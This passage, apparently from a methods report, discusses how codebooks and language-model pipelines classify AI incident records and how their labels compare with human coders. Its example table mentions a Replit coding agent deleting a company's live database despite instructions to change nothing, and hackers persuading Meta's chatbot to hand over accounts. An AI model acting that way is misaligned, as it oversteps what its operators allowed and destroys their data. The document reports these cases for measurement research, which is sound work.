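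The information needed to identify some mechanisms isn't public. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether 48 were harm by design or misuse, because outsiders can rarely find out which model was behind a deepfake or a piece of malware, let alone what its developer built it for. Kumar and colleagues flagged the AI's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. A basic question about mechanism was therefore in doubt for roughly a quarter of each collection. Clearer definitions would help with some of Kumar's cases but not much with Hoffmann's, because the articles usually don't contain the missing fact.

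None of these studies had the same people code the same incidents using equally detailed and well-tested categories for outcome and mechanism, so it is plausible but unproven that mechanisms are harder to code. Either way, evaluators should measure agreement on each field separately, because a good score on harm may not carry over to cause.

### Separate fields for outcome and mechanism

The most important rule is to ask separately what happened (the harm) and how it happened (the failure mode), and to store each answer in its own field, since a single field would leave one out. Jiao and colleagues illustrate this with the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The harm is loss of life, and the failure mode is over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design.

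Separate fields also make the data more useful. In the same study, 447 incidents involved the sexualization or sexual exploitation of a child. The most common primary failure modes were violation of social norms (138), malicious use (100) and breaches of regulation (78). By the paper's coding, stopping malicious users would not prevent most of these cases, though someone who had recorded only the outcome might assume it would.

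CSET's earlier codebook, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, splits the problem into smaller questions. Coders decide whether tangible harm occurred, ignoring whether AI was involved. They separately decide whether the event involved an AI system, whether the technology's behaviour can be directly linked to the harm, and whether anyone built or deployed the system to do harm. For the Instagram takeovers, the answers are fairly easy: yes to the first three questions and no to the last. Small factual questions like these make it less likely that a vivid outcome will influence the judgement about cause, an error that language models also make.

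The three-label scheme can be fixed by moving "theft" into the outcome field and splitting it into money taken, accounts or data taken, and AI models taken. The mechanism field can then have five values: attack on the AI system, misuse, malfunction, harm from normal operation, and unclear from the report. "Misuse" should include tools built for harm, because it is often unclear from reports whether a tool was built for harm or misused. Hoffmann has a good reason for keeping harm by design separate, since it calls for action against developers, while misuse calls for action against users. An optional extra field can record the distinction when a report names the tool.

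Before classifying what happened or how, coders need to check that the incident belongs in the database. Atherton and McGregor use a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They exclude an AI program that leaked employee data through ordinary access controls, because AI was the program's purpose and not the cause of the leak. By the same reasoning, an employee who steals a model on a hard drive may not have caused an AI incident, but someone who reconstructs a model by sending it thousands of questions probably has, if harm follows.

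### An order of precedence

Several mechanisms often operate at once, so the codebook has to specify which one becomes the primary label. One workable order is:

1. If someone deliberately got an AI system to act against the wishes of the organisation running it, choose "attack on the AI system".
2. Otherwise, if someone deliberately used an AI system to cause harm, choose "misuse".
3. Otherwise, if the system made an error or behaved unexpectedly, choose "malfunction".
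4. Otherwise, if the system worked as intended and still caused harm, choose "harm from normal operation".

At any step, if the report lacks the facts needed to answer, the coder stops and chooses "unclear from the report".

Attacks come before malfunctions because a successful attack nearly always makes the system misbehave. In the reverse order, most attacks would be labelled as malfunctions. Jiao and colleagues instead pick the mechanism closest to the harm. In the Instagram case, the last step before the harm was the chatbot sending a code to the wrong person, so their rule could well label the case a malfunction, while the order above labels it an attack. Two databases that follow different rules could therefore list different causes for the takeover, even if their records of it were otherwise identical.

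One drawback of this order is that a criminal who tricks ChatGPT into writing a phishing email counts as an attacker, although most people would call that misuse. A second field for contributing mechanisms solves most of this problem. It is also a good place to record failures of human oversight, which tend to accompany some other fault. Published counts should use only the primary label or state that one incident can appear several times.

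### An "unclear" option

Coders who lack an "unclear" option have to guess, and different codebooks make them guess in different directions. When a case could be either harm by design or integration harm, Hoffmann assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is a sensible presumption about people, but it means the count of integration harms partly reflects the rule. Li and colleagues had coders imagine the worst case when a report left the harm uncertain, so when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, the coders assumed the decision was wrong. Jiao and colleagues used a similar worst-case flag, which had a kappa of only 0.58.

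The option also needs a narrow meaning. In the MIT causal taxonomy, "other" covers both causes that are neither human nor AI and cases that are ambiguous, so a count of "other" means very little. Only about 1% of incidents have that label in each of the three causal fields. That is surprisingly low for news reports, given how often Hoffmann and Kumar's team were in doubt, although their questions were harder.

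Kumar and colleagues handle this better. They mark a field unknown when the source doesn't give the information, and use a separate flag when there is enough information but the answer is debatable. They also don't treat missing information as evidence of absence, since an article may not mention safeguards that existed. The sources didn't mention safeguards for 390 of the 487 records, and Kumar and colleagues left that field out of their quantitative analysis. A field that coders can rarely fill in is probably not worth including.

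The flag can also show how much the contested records affect a result. Among records in which an AI agent acted, 33% involved real harm. When Kumar and colleagues reassigned every contested record to make that share as low or as high as possible, it ranged from 27% to 42%. This range is more informative than a single percentage with a caveat.

### Boundary examples and quoted evidence

Coders can classify easy cases from definitions alone, but for hard cases they also need examples that show the boundaries between categories, with the reason for each decision. Kumar and colleagues give such examples for levels of autonomy. They also list all five records in which a research demonstration or a responsible disclosure did real harm, with the grounds for each.

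A starting set for the revised scheme might look like this:

| Incident | Outcome | Primary mechanism | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers persuade Meta's chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts | Accounts taken | Attack on the AI system | They got the chatbot to act against Meta's wishes; its excessive permissions are a contributing mechanism |
| Fraudsters imitate Arup executives on a video call | Money taken | Misuse | The deepfake tool may have worked exactly as designed |
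| A Replit coding agent deletes a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing | Data lost | Malfunction | Nobody attacked the agent or meant harm |
| A school's weapons detector mistakes a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuff a student | Loss of liberty | Malfunction | The student had no bodily injury, so "physical harm" is wrong |
| Scheduling software gives Starbucks staff erratic hours | Unstable income | Harm from normal operation | The software did what the company wanted |

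Coders should also copy out the passage that supports each label. The codebook in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, is a good model. For each field it gives the question, the permitted values, the rules for deciding between them and where to record the answer. It also requires a word-for-word quotation from the source for every label. If the coder finds a quotation for the outcome but not for the mechanism, the mechanism is "unclear". Kumar and colleagues point out that a quotation proves that the source made a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true.

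The best further boundary examples are cases on which people testing the codebook disagree. Li and colleagues had their two coders train together on a random 10% of the incidents before coding the rest separately. When two coders disagree on a case, either the codebook is missing a rule or the report doesn't contain enough information to decide, and both kinds of case are worth adding to the codebook. Those incidents should then stay out of any sample used to measure agreement, since the coders already know the answers.

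## Building the coding pipeline and tuning its instructions

Before a language model can apply a codebook, someone has to turn it into a prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each incident report. They also have to build a pipeline, the automated steps that collect the reports, send them to the model and store the labels. Two teams with the same codebook could get different labels because they built their pipelines differently.

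The MIT AI Incident Tracker is the most useful example because its developers have described how it works and how they tested it. It classifies the whole AI Incident Database using the MIT causal and domain taxonomies, the risk levels of the EU AI Act and a scale of harm severity. Its home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, gives a total of 1,600 incidents.

### Which text the model reads

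The shortest input is the database's own title and short description. By default, Mengesha and colleagues used these and the names of the companies and people involved when they searched for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm. Their software could also add the first 4,000 characters (roughly 650 words) of the first linked report that had any text. Descriptions are neutral, but the editor who wrote one has already decided what the incident was about. Cutting articles short is more likely to remove the mechanism than the outcome, since journalists usually put the harm at the top and the explanation further down.

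*Whose Risks Count?* takes the opposite approach. Its model receives a packet with every database record of the incident and the full text of the linked articles, and is told to read the whole packet before choosing any label. The instructions forbid outside knowledge and tell the model to treat the databases' own labels as claims to check, which is wise because definitions vary. For example, when hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, but the study reserves that term for whoever had authority over the system.

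*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 54,386 incidents drawn mostly from English and Chinese news, gives the model five news summaries per incident. The OECD's article-by-article vote makes it easy to see which article led to which label, but two short stories based on the same press release would outvote one detailed investigation.

The full packet is probably worth the cost for questions about mechanism, but the tracker's developer found that more text can mislead a model.

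### One request or several

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tracker's 2025 design, in which the software sent two requests per incident to Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. In the first, the model summarised the raw reports, listed the reported harms and chose the causal, domain and subdomain labels. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only the structured information about harms. Mylius left out the reports' commentary at this stage because it had contributed to misclassifications. An article that calls an event "terrifying" could plausibly raise a severity rating without adding any facts about the damage.

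The drawback is that if the model leaves a harm off the list in the first step, it can't rate that harm in the second. Longer chains have more steps that can go wrong. If three steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right for only 73% of incidents.

Separate requests make most sense when the questions need different rules. *Whose Risks Count?* uses one prompt to screen out events without actual harm, another to group records of the same incident, and a third to assign the labels. The grouping prompt includes a rule that would make no sense for labeling. It tells the model to keep records apart when unsure, because wrongly merging two records deletes an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

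Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few ratings were much further off, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. Disagreement was more common for harms that depend on interpretation than for harms a coder can count. Mylius doesn't say how many incidents the spot checks covered, so the 20% is only a rough guide.

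The tracker has since become more elaborate. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses its data, describes 30 severity ratings per incident. Each of ten kinds of harm has one rating for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm inferred from the information available. Rating inferred harm separately is a good idea because readers who distrust the inferences can leave them out. But 30 ratings for each of 1,498 incidents makes almost 45,000 ratings, far more than anyone is likely to check by hand.

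### Quotations, reasons and close calls

The tracker stores a short justification with every label. Mylius could usually tell from these where a classification had gone wrong. They are less useful as proof that a label is right, because a model can write a reason that contradicts its own summary, as in the OECD's entry on the Hyderabad bank warning.

*Whose Risks Count?* requires word-for-word quotations, which are a stricter test because software can check them. If a quotation doesn't appear in the packet, the label is void. This catches invented evidence with almost no effort, but it doesn't catch bad inferences. For example, the study labels the Amazon bear-spray incident as a lack of capability or robustness, based on a passage stating that an automated machine accidentally punctured the can. The passage is genuine, but it leaves open whether the robot malfunctioned or someone had left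 the can in its way.

The order of the label and the supporting quotation may also matter. Language models write from beginning to end, so a quotation can influence a label only if it comes first. The output format in *Whose Risks Count?* puts the label first. A model that reasons before answering may already have found the passage, but asking for the quotation first has no drawback.

The prompt also needs rules for cases that fit two labels. *Whose Risks Count?* has six, which the model applies in order. The first puts an incident under malicious actors if a person deliberately used AI to do harm, and under misinformation or system failures if the system failed on its own. The second separates harm to specific victims from harm to public opinion, and the third separates exposed personal data from an attack on the AI system itself.

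For a voice-cloning scam, the first two rules lead to "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". The Instagram takeovers are harder to classify because the rules conflict. The hackers deliberately used Meta's chatbot to do harm, so a model that stopped at the first rule would choose malicious actors. Under the third rule, the takeovers count as an attack on an AI system and belong under privacy and security. Testing the rules on a few known hard cases before using them would reveal conflicts like this one.

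### Doubtful cases and repeated runs

Mengesha and colleagues let the model answer "true", "false" or "indeterminate", and told it to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. Incidents with an indeterminate answer count only towards the upper estimate of harm. This suits a search meant to miss nothing. But their software also records "indeterminate" when three attempts to reach the model fail, so a network fault looks the same as a doubtful case. A separate code for technical failures would fix that.

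The instructions also need to offer "none of these categories fits" as an answer separate from "the report doesn't say". In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models vote on which of 20 security categories each incident belongs to, and "out of scope" counts as a correct answer for cases such as a biased hiring tool. Without that option, the models would have had to put the hiring tool in a security category.

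A model can label the same incident differently from one run to the next. Most providers offer a setting called temperature that controls this randomness, and Mengesha and colleagues set it near the minimum. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, instead had the model classify each incident three times and kept only the categories that appeared at least twice.

Majority voting works well against random errors. If each run is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't correct errors that recur on every run, such as when a model always labels voice-cloning scams as theft.

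### Choosing or training a model

Mengesha and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, and recorded the exact version for every run, which is good practice. The tracker's 2025 design used whichever version of Claude Sonnet was the latest, so its labels could have changed even if the prompt stayed the same. *Whose Risks Count?* uses a large model, Claude Opus 5.5, to code every incident and a smaller one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as a second coder on a fixed 10% sample. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may share some errors.

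Teams with enough labelled incidents can also fine-tune a model by training it further on them. Zhang and colleagues split 2,285 labelled incidents into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They compared fine-tuned versions of Qwen3, an openly available model, with the same models given only a prompt. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter version's accuracy from about 65% to 80% in classifying whether a human or an AI caused the incident. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.08 to 0.58 for subdomains.

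A score of 0.08 is so low that the prompt may be part of the cause. Experts made the answer key by correcting a language model's draft labels, so the fine-tuned models may also have learned some of that model's labelling tendencies. Still, fine-tuning is worth trying with several thousand labelled incidents. Most teams have far fewer and revise the prompt instead.

### MIT's pilot of June 2026

By June 2026 the tracker was using Claude Sonnet 4. MIT's team compared it with seven possible replacements: three other Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Kimi K2.5, and OpenAI's GPT 5.2.

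The team selected ten incidents, one from each of the seven MIT domains and a second from each of the three most common ones. This covered every domain but gave rare harms more weight than they have in the database. Malicious actors account for 38% of the incidents in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, but two of the ten in the pilot. Socioeconomic and environmental harms account for less than 2% of the incidents in that paper and one of the ten in the pilot.

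Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and independently classified each incident, using the same instructions as the models and no outside information. Their agreement became the human baseline. They then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels, which the team used to score the models. As explained earlier, this favours the models, because they are compared with a consensus while the humans are compared with each other.

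| Taxonomy | Ratings per reviewer | How the eight models did with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several met or exceeded the human baseline |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Four agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict |
| Causal | 30 | All comfortably exceeded the baseline |
| Domain | 10 | Most were near the baseline, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it |
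| Subdomain | 10 | Those below the baseline missed it by about one incident |

The human baselines were a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31 for harm severity, which wasn't very hard to exceed, and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's four risk levels, which run from minimal to unacceptable. Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all had negative kappas on the risk levels. Across all the models and prompts the team tried, 43% of the wrong ratings were too high and 57% were too low, so the models weren't simply too strict or too lenient. MIT suggests they had trouble telling the definitions of the levels apart.

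Ten incidents are too few to measure any of this precisely. Treating the reviewers' 0.56 as a correlation is a reasonable approximation, and it gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. MIT's team acknowledges the problem and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

But a larger test also suggests the EU risk levels are hard to assign. On the roughly 457 incidents that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing, all five of their model set-ups chose the right level only 50% to 54% of the time. Fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy by about three percentage points and lowered another's by nearly two. So wording is probably not the only problem. One likely reason is that the Act bases risk levels largely on what a system is for, while news articles concentrate on what it did.

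### Revising the prompt

After poor results on the EU taxonomy, MIT's team revised the instructions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 read each model's reasons for its ratings, especially where the ratings disagreed with the human consensus, and propose five clarifications. They tested each clarification separately and then all five together. Opus 4.6 with the combined prompt did best overall and matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

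The clarifications covered only the EU risk levels, but Opus 4.6 also improved on subdomains, from just below the human baseline to level with it or above. The longer prompt might have helped there too, but a single incident was enough to close the gap, so the improvement may just be variation between runs.

The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents to measure self-consistency. Opus 4.6 had the highest average across the five taxonomies, at 94%, and Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 69%. Haiku was still among the three models that most clearly exceeded the human baseline on severity, so a model can agree fairly well with people even if its classifications vary between runs.

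Prompt wording doesn't always matter this much. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) reports that different prompts produced almost the same distribution of labels when a model classified how organisations responded to incidents. This suggests that the totals are stable, but it is weaker evidence that individual labels are, since the model could assign 50 incidents to a category under each of two prompts without choosing the same 50.

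MIT announced a study with more incidents, more prompt revisions and a set of human-reviewed incidents kept aside for checking, and planned to reclassify the whole database with the improved pipeline. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Beside the tracker's charts, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other, with an "article forthcoming". On its home page, it still says that a systematic validation study is incomplete.

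The ten-incident pilot appears to be the main published evidence for that comparison so far. The charts already show 5% of incidents at the EU's "unacceptable" level and 26% at "high risk", although the models had done worst on this taxonomy.

### A workplace study that reused its test incidents

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tested their prompts on samples ten times larger. They wanted to know how often workplace incidents happen because an AI system has traits that workers don't want, such as imagination in a legal research tool. They used GPT-5 to classify 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database in three steps.

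The first step was to decide whether an incident happened at work. Two researchers labelled 100 incidents independently, with a kappa of 0.79, and then agreed on consensus labels. The model's kappa against those consensus labels was 0.66. After looking at the errors, the researchers added exclusions to the prompt and ran it again on the same 100 incidents, and kappa rose to 0.85. The final prompt excludes, for example, incidents that affected only customers and cases where someone used AI to commit a crime.

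In the second step, the model identified which of 171 job tasks the AI had been performing. This time the researchers reviewed the model's labels and marked whether they agreed, rather than labeling the incidents from scratch. Their kappa with each other was 0.89, and the model's kappa against their consensus was 0.76. The model's main error was to pick tasks that sounded plausible but belonged to the wrong sector. The researchers changed the prompt so that both the task and the sector had to match, reran it on the same 100 incidents, and got a kappa of 0.97.

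The third step was to judge whether an unwanted trait had caused the incident. The researchers again reviewed labels that the model had assigned. Agreement with the model was 0.90, compared with 0.87 between the two people, so they did not change the prompt. They concluded that unwanted traits had caused 179 of 214 workplace incidents, or 84%. This figure depends on all three steps.

The 0.97 is probably too high. People who have already seen a label tend to accept it, which blind review would have prevented. The two researchers agreed with each other more in the second and third steps than in the first, when they worked from scratch, although the questions also differed. The other problem is that the researchers used the same 100 incidents to find the errors and to measure the improvement.

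Requiring the sector to match is a general rule that should also help with other incidents. The revision therefore probably improved the prompt, though the second score can't show by how much.

### Why the score needs new incidents

When researchers revise a prompt after reading its errors, they fix the errors they saw but can miss rarer ones. A type of error that affects 1% of incidents has a 37% chance of not occurring in a sample of 100. If it doesn't occur, nobody will write a rule for it, and rerunning the same 100 incidents won't reveal it. A new rule can also cause errors elsewhere. For example, the exclusion for crime could remove a case in which an employee used a company's AI tool to falsify invoices, which is plainly a workplace incident, and the score won't fall if the sample contains no such case.

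Choosing the best of several prompts also inflates the score. Suppose six prompts are equally good and each gives the right label 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will average about 79% in a test of ten incidents and about 66% in a test of 100. Real prompts that differ by one clarification make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice.

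MIT's pilot had both problems. The team compared several models and prompts on ten incidents, and Opus 4.6 had drafted the clarifications after reading the models' disagreements with the answer key on those same incidents.

The solution is to split the human-labelled incidents at random into a development set and a held-out set before writing the prompt. The team can read the errors in the development set and revise the prompt as often as they like, but nobody uses the held-out set until the prompt is final. They then run the final prompt on the held-out set and publish that score. If they read the new errors and revise the prompt again, the held-out incidents become development data, and the team needs new ones for the next test.

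De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues had 1,156 other incidents. Labelling 100 of them from scratch would have taken relatively little work and given a fair estimate for the revised prompt.

A sample stops being unseen once someone uses it to refine a prompt. Rao and colleagues describe refining their classification prompt until its output matched human labels on an "unseen" 10% sample. They then ran a better check, using the prompt to classify the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks that other researchers had classified by hand. The model chose the right domain 83% of the time, about the same as the 84% agreement on their own sample of 50 risks. Tuning doesn't seem to have inflated the score much here, although the repository contains descriptions of risks, not news reports.

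Teams should split the data by incident, since a report of the Arup fraud in the tuning set would reveal the answer for another in the held-out set. Recent incidents are especially useful in the held-out set because the mix of incidents changes over time, and a prompt tuned on older cases may do worse on new ones. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found that incidents caused by overly imaginative AI became more common after 2022, while those caused by fast, unexplained decisions declined.

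The held-out set is also useful when the provider replaces the model. MIT plans to use its set to confirm performance as the tracker changes. This works as long as the team looks only at the scores. Each time someone reads the individual errors and adjusts the prompt, the set needs new incidents.

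## What comparisons with human coders have found

In most published tests, recent language models agree with human coders about as well as human coders agree with each other. But the tests are small and measure different things in different ways, so a higher score in one study than in another is weak evidence that the model tested there is better.

### 9,001 incidents coded by Claude

The most recent test is from November 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* examines whether companies had warned investors about a type of AI risk before it harmed anyone. Researchers merged records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into the DISC corpus of 9,001 incidents. They could match 1,901 of these to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

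Claude Opus 5.5 coded all 9,001 incidents. For each one, it chose a "risk type" from the 24 subdomains in MIT's domain taxonomy and recorded who suffered the harm. It chose an "impact layer" based on whether the harm arose in the system's own output, in how people used the system, or in society more widely. It also named the system's provider (roughly, whoever developed it) and its deployer (whoever put it to use).

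On 100 incidents, Opus reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. For a single label, the margin of error on a sample of this size would be about 0.06 either way.

Only one person coded the incidents in this check, so there is no measure of how well human coders agree with each other. The paper doesn't say that this person worked without seeing Opus's labels, or that the 100 incidents were chosen at random. It does say both about a second check, on 100 passages from company filings, where kappa was 0.89. The second result makes the first more believable, but a passage is usually a few sentences long, while an incident can come with many articles that contradict each other.

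The 0.92 also covers all the labels together, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers combined them. Combining labels can raise kappa. Suppose two coders answer three yes-or-no questions, use "yes" and "no" equally often, and agree 80% of the time on each question. Kappa is 0.60 for each question. If someone puts all the answers into one table with six categories, the coders still agree 80% of the time, but chance agreement falls from 50% to 17% and kappa rises to 0.76.

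The paper gives separate figures for each label only where it compares two models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the second coder, labelled a fixed sample of about 900 incidents. Over three runs, its kappa with Opus was:

- 0.88 to 0.90 for risk type
- 0.86 to 0.92 for providers
- 0.76 to 0.83 for who suffered the harm
- 0.73 to 0.80 for impact layer
- 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers

The sample was fixed, so different incidents can't explain the wide range for deployers. The models' answers must have varied from run to run, unless the researchers changed the instructions in between. The codebook's definition of a deployer may be part of the problem, because it includes researchers who test a product already on the market. When Stanford researchers found that speech recognition systems from five companies made more errors for Black speakers, Opus therefore named the researchers as the deployer. A coder who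 overlooked that rule would probably have chosen someone else.

The choice of impact layer is also debatable. Opus placed the Instagram takeovers in the layer for human interaction because the attackers had talked the chatbot into helping them. Another coder could reasonably choose the layer for the system's own behaviour, since the chatbot sent a security code to the wrong person. The codebook's rules for borderline cases conflict on risk type, and Opus labelled the takeovers an attack on an AI system.

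The models agreed more on risk type than on impact layer, even though risk type has 24 categories and six rules for close calls, while impact layer has only three categories. The chance correction probably accounts for some of that gap, because Opus put 58% of the matched incidents in a single layer, so two coders would often agree by luck. With that distribution, kappas of 0.73 to 0.80 correspond to raw agreement of roughly 85% to 89%.

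These differences make some of the study's findings more secure than others. The main result is that companies' filings disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. This result depends on risk type, one of the two most stable labels. The study also found that companies had already disclosed the relevant risk in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, but in only 24% where they merely deployed it. That comparison is less secure because it depends on the least stable label.

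### When two related models agree

Opus and Sonnet come from the same company, which probably trained them on much of the same text with similar methods, and they applied the same codebook to the same articles. They are therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes, which count as agreement.

Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question about 100 incidents, half of them "yes", and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 4 incidents and agree on about 68, which gives a kappa of 0.36. If they share 16 of their 20 errors, they will agree on 92 incidents and kappa will be 0.84, although each model is still 80% accurate.

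A person and a model can make the same mistake, for instance by trusting the same misleading article. But a person is less likely than a second model to share errors that come from the first model's training, so agreement with a careful person working independently is stronger evidence that a classification is correct.

When related models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so disagreement is more informative than agreement. The figure of 0.66 for deployers is therefore good evidence of a problem, while 0.90 for risk type is only weak evidence that the labels are right.

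Oddly, Opus agreed with the human coder at least as much as it agreed with Sonnet on any label. Opus may simply be a better coder than Sonnet. The same pattern would also appear if the human coder had seen Opus's labels first, if the 100 incidents were easier than average, or if combining the labels had raised Opus's measured agreement with the human coder.

The paper's main text also doesn't make clear that two of its coders were language models. It reports that "two independent coders" checked whether filings described the harm that later occurred and found a valid match in 89 of 94 incidents. An appendix identifies them as Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Their kappa of 0.79 on whether there was a match depends on very few cases, because only six of the 94 incidents were labeled a mismatch by either model.

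In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people halt AI systems, two coders (apparently both language models) labelled the incidents. The author then reviewed a sample of the cases on which they agreed and corrected any label that seemed wrong. This is a useful safeguard because a review of only the disagreements would miss any case where both coders made the same mistake.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku against panels of three and four people

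Mengesha and colleagues tested a much weaker model, but their test was fairer in some ways. They used two questions to check the software that searches the AI Incident Database for a particular kind of harm. One was about self-driving vehicles that caused injury or property damage, and the other was about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

Three people labelled a sample of incidents for the vehicle question, and four did so for the chatbot question. They filled in the same fields as the model without seeing its answers. The researchers then calculated kappa between every pair of people and between the model and each person. Comparing the model with individuals instead of a consensus avoids the main flaw of MIT's pilot.

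An incident was a full match if it involved both the right subject (for example, a self-driving vehicle) and the right risk event (for example, an injury). On full matches, the model agreed with human coders more than the coders agreed with each other. For vehicles, average kappa was 0.69 between the model and the coders and 0.56 among the coders. For chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68.

The results for the two parts of the question are less consistent. On the subject, the model beat the human baseline for vehicles (0.77 against 0.67) but not for chatbots (0.41 against 0.51). On the risk event, it came close for chatbots (0.83 against 0.87) but did much worse for vehicles (0.51 against 0.80). The paper's main text mentions only the full-match result, and the weaker figures are in an appendix.

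The model did badly on half of the vehicle question but well overall. One likely reason is that each half had three possible answers ("true", "false" and "indeterminate"), while a full match was either yes or no. If a person answers "false" and the model answers "indeterminate", they disagree about the risk event but agree that the incident isn't a full match. This probably happened often, because the model's instructions favoured "indeterminate" in doubtful cases.

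Mengesha and colleagues describe the exercise as a sanity check with negligible statistical power. They had only three pairs of people for vehicles and six for chatbots, and they ran one model once. One person's chatbot labels matched the model's perfectly. No other pair agreed perfectly, and they suspect that this person may have seen the model's answers. Without that pair, the model's average agreement with people on chatbots falls from 0.81 to about 0.75, which is still above the human baseline. For a proper test, they recommend at least five people per question, a second model and a second run.

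The sample is also poorly suited to finding missed cases, though it works well for finding false alarms. The researchers drew up to the same number of incidents from each of the model's full matches, partial matches and rejections, but nearly every incident in the database is a rejection. If 1% of 1,000 rejections were wrong, the model would have missed ten real cases, and someone who checked 20 of those rejections would have an 82% chance of finding none of them.

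The test also leaves out the number of people harmed. The panel estimated this number, but the paper reports no agreement figure for the estimates, even though a few greatly inflated counts dominated the software's totals for self-harm.

### Tests of older models

The earliest tests used OpenAI's GPT-4 and its relatives, and are now mostly of historical interest. In *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*, Chen, Do and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 classify 17 of the 628 incidents then in their copy of the AI Incident Database. They tried three kinds of prompt: plain instructions, two worked examples with reasons, and worked examples plus a request to act as three experts who vote on the answer. The third kind came closest to the team's own labels overall, but was only slightly better than worked examples alone.

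Two experts then rated the classifications from 1 to 10 without knowing which were the model's. GPT-4 averaged 7.73 on 11 incidents, while the team's work averaged 7.17 on 9. The experts complained of typing errors, wrong locations and inconsistent harm labels in the human work, but they also found the model's quality more variable. The two groups of incidents were different and very small, so the 0.56-point lead could easily be chance. Quality ratings also don't measure agreement.

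One of GPT-4's supposed errors suggests that the answer key was also unreliable. Chen and colleagues marked the model wrong for locating Stanford University in "Stanford" instead of Palo Alto, but the university's postal address is Stanford, California, so the model was arguably right.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*. They designed a detailed reporting form for attacks on AI systems, and three of them used it to tag five incidents. Coders could write their own tags, so the team measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two coders share by the total number of distinct tags they used. The three people averaged 0.71, ranging from 0.65 to 0.78 across incidents. ChatGPT's overlap with them was around 0.55, and the team recommended using language models only to support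 human coders.

Both figures are Jaccard indices, not kappas, and a Jaccard index is lower than the share of tags that two coders have in common. If two coders each write three tags and have two in common, they share two-thirds of their tags but score only 0.5. Assuming equal numbers of tags, 0.55 means that ChatGPT shared about 71% of its tags with a person, while 0.71 means that people shared about 83% with each other. The gap is modest, and the paper doesn't report which version of ChatGPT the team used or how many incidents it tagged. The people disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of the three had much less experience than the third.

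*What Comes After Harm?* used GPT-4 Turbo to look for ten kinds of response to an incident, such as an apology, a lawsuit or compensation, in 1,060 AIAAIC entries. The researchers checked 20 cases for each kind. In 87% of these cases, the model was right about whether the response had happened. Half the cases were positive and half negative, so chance agreement was 50%, and 87% is equivalent to a kappa of 0.74. The model scored 79% on identifying who was responsible for the response, with half marks for partly correct answers.

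The human figures of 93% and 90% in that study are uncertain because each pair of coders had only five cases in common. Accuracy also varied by category. It was 95% for lawsuits, penalties and changes in the law, which articles usually report explicitly, but 80% for investigations, compensation and changes to an AI system's design.

A balanced sample of 20 is also too small to validate the count of a rare response. The model found compensation in 6% of all entries, or about 64. If it missed compensation in 5% of the others, that would be about 50 more cases. A check of ten negative cases would include none of these missed cases 60% of the time.

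### The results side by side

The table includes two tests from the previous section, the MIT pilot and the workplace study by De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues. Figures are kappas unless labeled otherwise.

| Study | Model | Human-checked sample | People with each other | Model with people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 incidents, one person | Not measured | 0.92 across all labels | No human baseline, and no statement that the coder was blind |
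| Mengesha and colleagues, vehicles | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Three people | 0.56 | 0.69 | Only three pairs of people |
| Mengesha and colleagues, chatbots | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four people | 0.68 | 0.81 | One person may have seen the model's answers |
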